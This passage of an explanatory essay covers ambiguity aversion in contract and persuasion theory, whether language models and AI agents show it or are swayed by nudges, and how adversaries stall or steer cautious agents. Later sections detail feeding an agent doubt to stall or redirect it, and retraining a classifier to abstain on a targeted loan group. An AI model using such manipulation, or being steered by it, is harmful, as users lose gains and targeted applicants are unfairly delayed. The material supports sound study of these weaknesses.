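Krähmer (2017), in *Information disclosure and monopolistic screening*, shows that a seller can create the correlation herself by secretly choosing how the buyer tests the product. A car dealer, for instance, might vary the tyres on a test drive so that the buyer can't tell whether the car or the tyres made the drive feel sporty. In Krähmer's example, a buyer can take up to two units, which are worth either $100 or $200 each to him. He has a private hunch about which, but needs a test to find out. Test *k* gives a reading of *k*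 if the value is low and *k* + 1 if it is high. The seller picks the test at random with known probabilities and doesn't reveal which.

A buyer who sees a reading of 10 knows that he took either test 10 and has a low value, or test 9 and has a high value. He reports his reading, and the seller compares it with the test she used:

| Report minus test number | Units sold | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 |
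| 1 | 2 | $400 |
| Anything else | 0 | Penalty *T* |

An honest buyer always pays what the goods are worth to him. A buyer who reports 9 instead of 10 gets a $200 unit for $100 if he took test 9, but pays the penalty if he took test 10. If the two tests are equally likely, a penalty of $100 is enough to deter him. If he is 90% sure that his value is high, the penalty must be $900. He can't gain from any other lie. One unit costs the seller $50 to produce and two cost $200, so if high and low values are equally common, she earns the full average surplus of $125.

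The buyer must be unable to recognize the test, and someone must be able to verify afterwards which test the seller used. Krähmer shows that a third party who collects fines from both sides when their reports conflict can replace this verification. If the buyer's initial information directly affects his value, not only his beliefs about it, the seller also needs a condition like Crémer and McLean's.

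Ivanov (2023), in *Perfect Robust Implementation by Private Information Design*, gets full extraction with only two secret rules and no penalties. In a simple case, the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and his reading is equally likely to be his value or 100 minus his value. A buyer who sees 30 knows that the good is worth $30 or $70. If he reports a reading of *r*, the seller charges *r* under the first rule and 100 − *r* under the second. So whatever he reports, he pays $50 on average, which is also the good's average value to him.

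Ambiguity aversion doesn't protect the buyer from either scheme. He breaks even under every test or rule if he is honest, but may lose money if he lies. A maxmin buyer who has no idea which test the seller used is easier to deter from lying than a Bayesian, since any positive penalty is enough. By contrast, the hidden price rules of di Tillio and colleagues don't work on Bayesians, because the most a buyer can lose by lying under those rules is a purchase that would have gained him nothing.

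### When imprecise beliefs protect a buyer

Crémer and McLean's side bets depend on the seller knowing exactly what each type of buyer believes. Lopomo and colleagues later studied a designer who knows only a range of beliefs for each type and wants contracts that work for every belief in the range. They find that full extraction is still possible if the ranges satisfy a set-valued version of Crémer and McLean's condition, but fails if the ranges are wide enough.

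Suppose each buyer's probability of X could be up to 1/6 above or below the figure in the earlier table. The $20 buyer's range is then 1/6 to 1/2, and the $40 buyer's is 1/2 to 5/6. Both types might put the probability of X at 1/2, in which case both would value any given bet the same. Any bet that the $20 buyer would accept is then also acceptable to the $40 buyer, who can claim the lower value and keep at least $20, however high the stakes. Lopomo and colleagues find that under some conditions the designer can do no better than offer everyone a single contract, which may be as simple as a fixed price.

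A maxmin buyer gets less protection, because he judges each bet only by the belief that makes it look worst. Suppose the ranges extend 1/12 either side of the original probabilities. The $20 buyer now fears that X has probability 5/12, so the seller has to improve his bet by $5, to −$35 if X and $25 if Y. The $40 buyer fears that X has probability 3/4, which would make this bet still cost him $20 on average, so he stays honest. If the original probabilities are correct, the $20 buyer gains $5 on average. The seller earns $27.50 per buyer instead of $30, well above the $20 from a fixed price.

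The buyer benefits here because the seller has to compensate him for taking a bet with unclear odds. In the full-insurance auction, the same kind of doubt benefited the seller, because she could remove the bidder's exposure to unclear odds and charge him for doing so.

### Trading with someone who knows more

James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed in 1992 that an ambiguity-averse investor who starts with cash has a range of prices at which he neither buys an asset nor sells it short. Suppose an asset pays $100 if some event happens. A maxmin investor whose priors for the event range from 0.3 to 0.7 buys below $30, sells short above $70, and doesn't trade in between. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.5 wants to trade at any price other than $50.

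If a dealer who knows that the true probability is 0.3 offers the asset for $45, the Bayesian buys it and loses $15 on average, while the maxmin investor declines and loses nothing. But if the dealer knows no more than the maxmin investor does and the true probability is 0.7, the maxmin investor's caution makes him miss an average profit of $25.

A more careful Bayesian would ask why the dealer wants to sell. Suppose he thinks the dealer knows the probability, and that it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. He can then work out that the dealer would sell at $45 only if it is 0.3, so he refuses to buy. The maxmin investor therefore has an advantage over a Bayesian whose prior leaves out what the dealer might know, but not over this one.

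The protection also depends on what the investor owns. A maxmin investor who already holds the asset values it at $30 and will sell it for $31, even to a dealer who knows it is worth $70. The Bayesian would not sell for less than $50. An agent with Bewley's inertia would keep the asset until someone offered more than $70, so he is protected whether he starts with cash or the asset.

### A pessimistic buyer can get a lower price

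A cautious buyer is willing to pay less, and a seller who knows this may cut her price. Lang and Wasser's model relies on this effect. In their main example, restated here in dollars, a good is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100 to a buyer. He privately receives a message about the good, and the seller then sets a price, knowing how the messages work but not which one he received.

In the first case, the information is unambiguous. The buyer gets message 1 whenever the good is worthless and two thirds of the time when it is worth $100, and gets message 2 otherwise. The good is worth $40 on average after message 1 and $100 after message 2. The seller earns the most by charging $40, at which price the buyer always buys and gains $10 on average.

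Now suppose the messages also depend on an outside event. If the event doesn't happen, they work as before. If it does, messages 1 and 2 arrive only when the good is worthless, and a third message arrives when it is worth $100. The seller and a Bayesian buyer both think the event has a 10% chance of happening. The cautious buyer considers any probability possible and puts equal weight on the best and worst cases (α = ½).

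| Message | Average value without the event | Value with the event | Most the cautious buyer will pay | Most the Bayesian will pay | Frequency, by the seller's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $0 | $20 | $38.30 | 78.3% |
| 2 | $100 | $0 | $50 | $90 | 16.7% |
| 3 | Never sent | $100 | $100 | $100 | 5% |

The seller charges the cautious buyer $20, since a price of $50 would earn her only about $10.80 on average. He always buys, so he gains $30 on average whether or not the event happens. The Bayesian pays $38.30 and gains only $11.70.

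Part of the cautious buyer's advantage comes from dynamic inconsistency. At a price of $25, the buyer would prefer beforehand to plan on buying whatever the message, but he would refuse to buy after seeing message 1. Because he can't stick to the plan, the seller has to charge less. Lang and Wasser show that ambiguity can also help a maxmin buyer who always carries out his plan. The best unambiguous information for the buyer would lower the price to about $18.70, and they construct ambiguous information that lowers it to about $15.90.

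Too much pessimism can hurt an agent. If the buyer in the table put a weight of 0.9 on the worst case, he would pay at most $4 after message 1 and $10 after message 2. The seller would then earn more by charging $100 and selling only after message 3, and the buyer would gain nothing.

A seller who designs the information can benefit too, but only from a buyer who gives the best case some weight. In another of their examples, a buyer with α = 0.2 joins a scheme with a price of $56, although the good is worth only $50 on average. He hopes the messages will warn him off when the good is likely to be a poor match. If the seller again gives the outside event a probability of 10%, she earns $53.20 on average. The buyer values the arrangement at $0.40 beforehand, but by the seller's estimate he loses $5.20. She exploits his optimism, and a maxmin buyer would not take part.

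### Comparing the two kinds of agent

The table compares a Bayesian agent with a cautious agent in eight settings. The cautious agent follows maxmin in all but the last, where α = ½.

| Setting | Designer's result with a Bayesian | Designer's result with a cautious agent | Bayesian's average result | Cautious agent's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trial | Status quo survives 75% of the time | Status quo always survives | ½ | 0 |
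| Sales job covering two regions | 1 | 5/4 | ¼ | 0 |
| Hidden price rules, one buyer | $21 | $26 | $5 | $0 |
| Secretly chosen product test | $125 | $125 | $0 | $0 |
| Side bets on a rival's type, beliefs within 1/12 | $30 | $27.50 | $0 | $2.50 |
| Informed dealer sells a $30 asset for $45 | $15 | $0 | −$15 | $0 |
| Informed dealer buys a $70 asset as cheaply as possible | $19 | $39 | −$19 | −$39 |
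| Product information that depends on an outside event | $38.30 | $20 | $11.70 | $30 |

Neither kind of agent is easier to exploit in general. The ambiguity-averse agent does worse in four of these settings and better in three, but the choice of settings is too arbitrary for the count to mean much. Which agent does worse depends on the environment, especially on whether the designer can arrange the ambiguity so that it makes only the agent's better alternatives look bad.

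Whether an ambiguity-averse agent is easier to exploit also depends on dynamic consistency. A maxmin voter who kept to his plan would limit the politician to at most 75%, as a Bayesian voter does. Consistency would not help the salesperson or the buyer facing hidden price rules, because they receive no news that could change their plans.

In the dealer's case, whether the Bayesian loses money depends on how good his prior is. With a prior of 0.3 instead of 0.5, he would turn down the asset at $45 and lose nothing. The cautious investor also needs good judgement, because with a range of 0.5 to 0.7 he would buy at $45 and lose the same $15.

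## Do language models show ambiguity aversion and attachment to defaults?

Language models usually pick the bet with known odds in Ellsberg's puzzles, and AI agents that shop or use websites for people react strongly to defaults and to the order of offers. This behaviour resembles that of the agents who are exploited in the theories, but it could have other causes. A Bayesian who breaks ties in favour of known odds would give the same answers to the puzzles, and an agent may keep a default because it treats the default as advice.

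### What models choose in urn puzzles

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B a choice between two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held red and black in an unspecified ratio. A red ball paid the same prize from either urn. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people do. One version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral, but its choices largely followed the order in which the prompt listed the options.

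Sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity, so Tak and colleagues tried to induce sadness in the models. Prompting Qwen3-4B to act sad made it choose the urn with known contents slightly more often, the opposite of the human effect. Adding a "sadness" vector to its internal activations made it choose that urn less often, especially when the prize was large. The vector had a similar effect on the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, but Qwen3-8B's choices were erratic.

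Older and larger models answered even more uniformly. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used Ellsberg's two-urn puzzle, which asks about bets on both colours. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave the ambiguity-averse answer in all 100 runs. Across six questions about preferences, larger and newer models tended to answer more like people, which Bini and colleagues tentatively attribute to training on human feedback. Telling the models to act as rational investors who maximize expected utility raised the share of rational answers to these questions by only about 4 percentage points.

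In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less consistent when they changed the story. They gave it the three-colour urn and two business problems with the same probabilities. In one, a manufacturer prepares for one of three possible regulations. In the other, an importer chooses among mangosteen, durian and rambutan. Mangosteen has a 1/3 chance of becoming popular, and the other two share the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. GPT-4 was ambiguity-averse with the urn and the regulations but ambiguity-seeking with the fruit. Confusing wording may have contributed to this reversal, since the importer can afford two types of fruit but the question asks for only one. GPT-3.5 often answered illogically and showed no clear attitude to ambiguity.

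These urn studies cover small or older models, so the strongest agents of late 2026 may choose differently.

### Why choosing the known urn does not show maxmin behaviour

A Bayesian who thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn values a bet on either urn the same. If he must choose, he loses nothing by always choosing the known urn, whichever colour wins. A model that chooses the known urn 100% of the time could therefore be breaking ties in favour of stated odds. The task that Tak and colleagues used provides even weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion because red always wins, so a Bayesian who suspects that the unknown urn holds fewer red balls than black would strictly prefer the known one.

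In Ellsberg's variant with 49 winning balls in 100 in the known urn, a Bayesian who gives the unknown urn even odds is no longer indifferent and would switch to it. A maxmin agent who considers every mix possible would stay with the known urn even if it held only one winning ball. Lowering the known odds step by step would show how much chance of winning a model will give up to avoid ambiguity, which can't be learned from how often it chooses the known urn at even odds. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) similarly has models choose between a stated percentage chance of $100 and a chance described only in words. However, its prompts tell the models to answer without reasoning, so its results are weak evidence about agents that reason before they act.

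Ellsberg's puzzle and the usual human answer also appear in models' training data. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) attributes decision biases in language models to copying from such text, and tests this with two invented currencies, Tanas and Tenits. One prompt told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These statements put an upper limit on what a Tana is worth in Tenits, but they don't imply that people value a Tenit more. A model that favours Tenits after this prompt is probably responding to the pattern of the words. Invented objects could also make Ellsberg's puzzle harder to recognize in an urn task.

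Even people who avoid ambiguity may not be guarding against the worst case. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, found that 55% of a representative sample of 708 Americans preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous one that was always more likely to win. No maxmin agent would do this. An experimenter could test a model in the same way with a bet that two balls drawn from the unknown urn, with replacement, will match. If the share of red balls is *p*, the bet wins with probability

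$$p^2+(1-p)^2\ge\tfrac12$$

A model that chose a known 49% chance over this bet would be avoiding unstated odds even when every possible mix favoured them.

Some evidence suggests that models can act as if they had a single probability even when they aren't given one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their own chances of success and compared the estimates with their decisions. The decisions were approximately rational given those estimates, though every model showed some risk aversion. This is some evidence against maxmin, but the models had to give a single number, and that number may already include an allowance for the worst case.

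In other settings, models' choices can shift without a matching change in their stated beliefs. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. They did so without making the odds any less clear, since the models' estimates of the risky asset's chances barely changed and stayed close to the Bayesian answer.

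Models may not have a stable attitude to uncertainty. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models in a portfolio task. All of them were risk-averse and rejected options that were worse in every respect, but their preferences changed with the prompt, and adding a third option could change how they ranked the first two. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to have a chosen risk attitude, so developers may be able to set a model's attitude to ambiguity as well. A designer who plans to exploit an agent's caution would need to know how that agent responds to the exact wording of the offer.

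### Defaults and highlighted options

The evidence that presentation affects AI agents is stronger. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had models choose from a table of options with several attributes. They tested three standard nudges: preselecting an option, suggesting one, and highlighting some of the information. The models were much more susceptible to these nudges than people were. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their choices, and showing them examples of human choices made them more human-like, but neither removed the sensitivity. Nudges optimized with a model of human decision-making improved the performance of some language models.

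*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) studied agents that operate websites through the same screens as people. It adapted an experiment in which two nudges had influenced people, and found that agents from several model families were susceptible too. The study points out that such nudges are ordinary features of websites, so agents encounter them even without an attacker, and that the user suffers the consequences of a bad choice.

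A default or a highlight doesn't make any probability less certain, so these experiments show sensitivity to presentation and cannot establish ambiguity aversion. They also don't show that the agents become attached to what they have. Tak and colleagues tested attachment by asking models for the least they would accept to sell small items, such as a mug or a notebook, and the most they would pay to buy them. Loss aversion and Bewley's inertia both predict that the selling price will be at least as high as the buying price. Every model they tested gave a lower selling price than buying price. Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89, so a trader who sold it an item at the higher price and bought it back at the lower one would take $2.72 from it each time.

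Tak and colleagues suspected that the models treated selling as getting rid of something unwanted, so they described the item as an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. Qwen3-4B still asked for only $4.13. Another possible explanation is that training to be helpful makes models quote a "fair" price instead of bargaining for themselves. Qwen3-4B also showed little loss aversion when it could accept or reject coin-flip gambles.

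A default can therefore easily steer an agent that isn't attached to it. To find out why the default works, an experimenter could tell the agent that a coin toss selected it. If the agent then stopped favoring the default, it had probably been treating the default as advice. If it stopped only once it knew all the odds, inertia under ambiguity would be the better explanation.

### Shopping and bargaining

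Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI assistants look for services on behalf of customers and businesses send them proposals. The order in which three identical businesses appeared in search results made only a modest difference, but the order in which proposals arrived mattered much more. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time, without waiting to compare it with others. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring a contractor.

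If all the proposals are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the assistant takes the first one. But once businesses learn that assistants behave this way, they gain more from replying quickly than from offering a better price or service. A fast seller could then charge more than a slower rival and still win the customer.

The maxmin buyer in the secret falling-price sale also accepts an early offer, because he fears that a rival will take the good before the next offer comes. The assistants may instead stop once they have an acceptable proposal. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by guaranteeing that the first proposal will remain open until all the others have arrived. A maxmin buyer would then wait, so an assistant that still accepted at once would be showing an order effect.

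Researchers have also begun to study negotiations with AI agents on both sides. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), one agent sells a real consumer product and another tries to buy it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses a supply-chain problem in which the buyer privately knows whether demand is high or low. Its experiment varied the buyer's type, which side made the first proposal, and the two sides' patience, which had four settings. It repeated each of the 16 combinations 15 times with each of nine models, for 2,160 negotiations in total.

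The prompts in the supply-chain experiment gave the agents all the parameters of the game but not the best strategy, so the experimenters could compare the agents' bargaining with a known equilibrium. However, the results cannot show the agents' attitude to ambiguity, because the agents never faced unknown odds about each other. Repeating the negotiations without disclosing the odds of high demand would show whether ambiguity changes how the agents bargain.

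### Testing ambiguous persuasion and contracts directly

None of these experiments gave an AI agent an ambiguous contract or message, so they don't show whether the politician's trial or the employer's vague bonus would work on AI agents. An experimenter could test this by making small changes to the earlier examples.

For persuasion, the agent would take the voter's place in the politician's revealing test. It would state a plan for choosing between the new policy and the status quo, receive message A or B, and then choose. Comparing the plan with the choice would distinguish an agent that is merely cautious and always prefers the status quo from one that changes its mind whichever message it receives, which is the inconsistency the politician exploits.

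The agent would take the salesperson's job under the employer's ambiguous contract, except that a sale in the region that counts would pay 1.6 instead of 1.5 to avoid a tie. Covering both regions earns the agent 0.05 on average under either rule. Covering one region earns 0.55 on average if that region counts and loses 0.25 if it doesn't. A Bayesian would expect at least 0.15 from covering only the region he thinks is more likely to count.

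| Kind of agent | Plan before the message | Choice after the message | Sales job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian who considers both meanings equally likely | New policy | New policy | One region |
| Maxmin, reconsiders after the message | New policy | Status quo | Both regions |
| Maxmin, keeps to its plan | New policy | New policy | Both regions |
| Always takes the certain outcome | Status quo | Status quo | Neither region |

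The maxmin predictions assume that the agent considers every urn composition and both payment rules possible, and that it can't commit to choosing a region by tossing a coin. The experimenter would also need to repeat the tasks with new stories and labels, since GPT-4's attitude to ambiguity reversed when the task described a fruit order instead of an urn.

The payoffs should affect something the agent is working on, such as the budget it can spend for a user. When Tak and colleagues offered a model $20 or $30, it produced a long chain of reasoning about whether an AI that cannot receive money should answer "indifferent", then chose the $30. A model's answers about imaginary prizes may be poor evidence of how it would handle a real purchase.

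Clear-cut predictions also avoid a statistical problem. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) measured how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility, partly with Ellsberg-style urns. The method assumes expected utility, so it cannot test for ambiguity aversion. Replacing expected utility with maxmin is difficult because the fitting procedure relies on smooth functions, and the minimum over priors has a kink wherever the worst-case prior changes. Smoothing those kinks adds a parameter whose effect is hard to distinguish from randomness in the language model's choices.

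A long series of varied choices would be more informative than any single puzzle. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested people this way, with both known and unknown odds. Their subjects' choices were as consistent with expected utility under unknown odds as under known ones, although other theories could potentially explain more of the choices when the odds were unknown. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 language models when the odds were explicit and when the models saw only a history of outcomes. An experimenter could increase or reduce the ambiguity by varying the length of such a history, without mentioning an urn.

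## Can an adversary stall or steer a cautious AI agent by making it uncertain?

Many AI systems stop, or hand the decision to a person, when their confidence that acting is safe is too low. An adversary who can lower that confidence can therefore stop the system without designing a contract or a selling rule. People already immobilize driverless cars, and researchers have shown how to make classifiers decline to classify chosen cases.

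### How little doubt it takes

Suppose an agent can take an action that gains 10 if it works and loses 90 if it fails. Its fallback is to do nothing, which is worth 0. If the probability of failure is *p*, acting is worth

$$10(1-p)-90p=10-100p$$

A maxmin agent uses the highest failure probability in its set of priors, so it acts only if that probability is at most 0.1. Suppose its best estimate is 0.02 and the highest value in the set is 0.05. Acting is then worth 5 in the worst case, so the agent acts. If an adversary raises the highest value to 0.11, acting is worth −1 in the worst case, and the agent stops. If the true probability is still 0.02, the agent's user misses out on an average gain of 8 each time this happens.

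The adversary can stop a maxmin agent without making failure look likely. The effect of a warning depends on how many times more likely the agent thinks the warning is if the action would fail than if it would work. A Bayesian who starts with a 0.02 probability of failure stops only if he puts this ratio above 5.4. The maxmin agent, whose upper bound on the probability of failure starts at 0.05, stops if it can't rule out a ratio of just over 2.1. A possible ratio of 2.35 raises that bound to 0.11. If the adversary sends the same warning every time, a Bayesian who knows this ignores it, but the maxmin agent still stops if it considers it possible that the sender is honest.

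Before the warning arrived, this agent would have planned to ignore it. If the sender might warn every time, a plan to stop after warnings could mean never acting, which is worth 0, while always acting is worth at least 5. The agent abandons its plan to ignore the warning for the same reason that the voter abandons theirs in the politician's ambiguous trial. By stopping, the agent also loses the chance to find out that the warning was false.

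An agent that gives some weight to the best case is harder to stop. With α = 3/4 and a lowest failure probability of 0.01, it keeps acting until the upper bound passes 0.13. The stakes matter too. If success gains *G*, failure loses *L* and the fallback is worth *F*, the highest failure probability a maxmin agent will accept is

$$\frac{G-F}{G+L}$$

Raising the loss from 90 to 990 lowers this limit from 0.1 to 0.01. If the loss stays at 90 but the fallback carries a loss of 5, perhaps because a stopped car blocks a lane, the limit rises to 0.15. Agents are therefore easiest to stop when their mistakes cause very large losses and they treat stopping as causing none.

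### Stalling, steering and bargaining pressure

An adversary stalls an agent by making every option except the fallback look bad. This helps anyone who benefits from the agent's inaction, such as a taxi driver competing with driverless cabs.

An adversary can steer the agent by casting doubt only on the options that the adversary doesn't want it to choose. Suppose the agent could also buy a service that gains its user 3 for certain. It prefers the original action, which is worth 5 in the worst case. A firm that sells the service only has to raise the agent's upper bound on the chance of failure above 0.07 to make the sale, and the user then gets 3 instead of an average of 8. The employer's ambiguous contract likewise makes only the shortcuts look bad. But the firm has to avoid making its own service look risky too, because the agent might then do nothing.

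Bargaining pressure is different because it doesn't require the agent to be uncertain. Other people take what they want because they know the agent will give way. A driver who sees a pedestrian step into the road may be quite sure what the pedestrian will do. Any driver who cares enough about collisions will brake, whether or not they are Bayesian.

To stall or steer an agent by making it uncertain, an adversary must control some evidence that the agent takes seriously, know roughly how close the agent is to its limit, and keep the agent from easily resolving the doubt. It must also put resources into each false alarm, and it may face a penalty if caught. An adversary that relies on bargaining pressure instead needs to know only that the agent will yield, but it risks being wrong about that.

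### Robots that freeze in crowds

Machines can stall even without an adversary. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause (2010) studied the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, a robot's planning software rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that robots freeze in crowds mainly because they don't account for people making room for them. Uncertainty adds to the problem. The further ahead the software predicts, the less certain its predictions of each person's position become, until every route crosses somewhere a person might be. But even a robot that could predict each person's path perfectly would freeze in front of a group walking shoulder to shoulder if it didn't account for them making room. In one run in a university cafeteria, a robot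 hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

Trautman collected data on 488 runs in that cafeteria. At densities close to one person per square metre, software that modelled people and the robot making room for each other did about as well as human remote operators. Software that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Narrowing the robot's set of priors about each person would therefore not have been enough to prevent freezing, so freezing is a poor example of ambiguity aversion.

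Later work keeps the idea of cooperation. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) treats people's responses as probabilistic, on the grounds that a robot that counts on one definite response is too assertive. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a service robot in simulation and almost eliminated freezing. Over 30,000 test episodes, the robot ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of episodes at every crowd size. But it hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of episodes with five pedestrians and in 17.4% with ten.

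The training penalized running out of time as heavily as hitting someone, which may help explain the collisions. With the payoffs in the earlier example and a collision rate of 17.4%, setting out would be worth at most −7.4, so a Bayesian would also stay put.

### Traffic cones

Denver police say one man has egged Waymo's driverless taxis about 30 times since the company began offering rides there in September 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that he stops the taxis with his own car and traffic cones. Waymo says it has had to take cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning. The man has so far spent little more than his time and the price of the eggs. The district attorney's office said it didn't believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage, but officials are still investigating.

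Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, explains that Waymo programs its cars to treat cones as no-go zones. A cone is therefore an easy way to stop one, but the car may just be following a rule, without being uncertain about anything. The man's own car was also in the way, which would have stopped a human driver too. Tangermann adds that protesters have paralyzed Waymos by using cones to obstruct their cameras. This is closer to the model because it removes evidence the car needs to judge whether moving is safe.

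### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed road crossings as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. He explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Planetizen) that pedestrians usually let cars go first even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. Suppose going first saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds. She should wait if the chance that the car won't stop is above 1 in 100,000, and few human drivers are that reliable. If a car always yields, she can cross safely whenever it has enough room to brake.

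According to UC Santa Cruz, his university, Millard-Ball thinks driverless cars may encourage a shift towards neighbourhoods built around pedestrians, though their slowness in city traffic may also put off potential users. The result depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that people may keep waiting while human drivers and computers share the roads.

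Evidence from automated vehicles is mixed. Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found the cars overly cautious, and one said other drivers dare to cut in because a robotaxi won't compete for a lane. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026), however, pedestrians behaved more cautiously around automated vehicles, possibly because they were unsure how the vehicles would respond. If so, their uncertainty currently protects the cars, but that protection may fade as people gain experience.

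A car can also avoid bargaining pressure by sometimes not yielding. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a controller that repeatedly chooses between slowing the car and maintaining its speed. The controller is more likely to slow the car as the car and the pedestrian get closer, but there is always some chance that it will keep going. Each of 27 volunteers made 20 crossings in front of a real vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and the volunteers had to take small steps.

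Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle won 43%. The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best if they treated a clash as only as bad as a 3-second delay, though a real collision would be far worse. A passenger could cut the vehicle's power, and had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved in those stops all said they were deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard. Their comments support Millard-Ball's argument, since a guaranteed stop made them bolder. But Soni and Fox didn't test a car that always yields, so the experiment doesn't show how much the vehicle's occasional refusal to yield helped.

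### Systems that abstain when uncertain

A classifier with an abstention option answers only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the case to a person or a slower process. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dishonest operator can abuse this option. A lender, for example, could lower the model's confidence for applicants it doesn't want and send them into a long review. Regulators would see fewer outright rejections, and the delay would look like ordinary caution.

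In one experiment, researchers retrained a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. They targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of the data. The retraining aimed to leave the model only 60% confident in the correct answer for this group. The model was still right about 94% of the time for the group and its overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an audit that checked only accuracy would have missed the change. A rule that tolerates a 10% chance of error would reject these predictions because of the model's stated confidence, even though only about 6% of them were wrong.

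An auditor can detect the manipulation by comparing confidence with accuracy, since the altered model is right much more often than its confidence implies. Rabanser and colleagues add a cryptographic proof that lets the auditor make this comparison without seeing the model. The check took less than half a second per record for the loan model, but more than five minutes per image for a model that estimated age from faces. The audit becomes unreliable if the auditor's data contain too few people from the targeted group. Confidence and accuracy can also diverge by accident, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bad intent.

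Outsiders can also trigger abstention. Rabanser and colleagues describe 2023 work by Lorenz and others in which an attacker tampers with training data or inputs to make a system abstain on many cases. The system then becomes less useful, or its owner has to pay for more human review. This is stalling in the model's sense. In the lender's case, by contrast, the operator wants the system to abstain, and this harms the applicants.

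### Would the economic mechanisms work too?

These cases show that people can immobilize cautious machines and that both operators and outsiders can manipulate a model's confidence. We can only infer that a maxmin AI agent would also fall for ambiguous contracts, trials and selling rules. None of the cases establishes that the system had a set of priors and judged its options by the worst one. An abstaining classifier typically compares a single confidence score with a threshold, and a Bayesian who trusted a falsely lowered score would stop too.

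The economic mechanisms also depend on announced rules and commitment, whereas someone can block a camera without announcing or promising anything. The urn puzzles given to language models don't settle whether AI agents follow maxmin either.

An experimenter could use the ambiguous warning to test the connection. One group of agents would learn exactly how many times more likely the warning is before a failure than otherwise, say 1.7. Another would learn only that the ratio is between 1 and 2.4. Every agent would start with an estimated failure probability of 0.05 and state a plan before receiving the warning. With a ratio of 1.7, the warning would raise that probability to about 0.08, so the first group should act. If the second group planned to act but stopped after the warning, that would be evidence of the dynamic inconsistency that ambiguous persuasion exploits.

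### When stopping is the right choice

Stopping may be right even if an adversary caused the doubt, especially when a mistake is irreversible and the agent can still act later. Suppose the agent can pause to find out whether the action would fail, which lowers its payoff by 1. If *p* is the probability of failure, pausing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1. At the best estimate of *p*, 0.02, pausing is worth 8.8 and acting at once is worth 8, so even a Bayesian should pause. An adversary can still do damage by raising a new doubt after every check, since ten checks would use up the whole expected gain of 9.8.

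If the agent can't check whether a warning is genuine, the right response depends on what share of warnings are. Suppose the failure probability is 0.5 after a genuine warning and 0.02 after a false one. Stopping saves 40 on average when the warning is genuine and gives up 8 on average when it is false, so stopping is better if more than one warning in six is genuine. An adversary can push the share below that level by sending enough false warnings. The agent then does better on average by ignoring every warning, including the genuine ones.

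Continuing despite uncertainty can also go badly. On November 6, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi came up behind traffic that the California Highway Patrol was holding back while it cleared debris from a freeway. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards a gap until officers closed it. According to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California regulators banned the company's cars from freeways that month after a string of incidents. Waymo then issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic.

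But a stopped machine can harm or delay others, and the agent should count that against stopping. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes stuck behind two Waymos at an intersection before she called the police.

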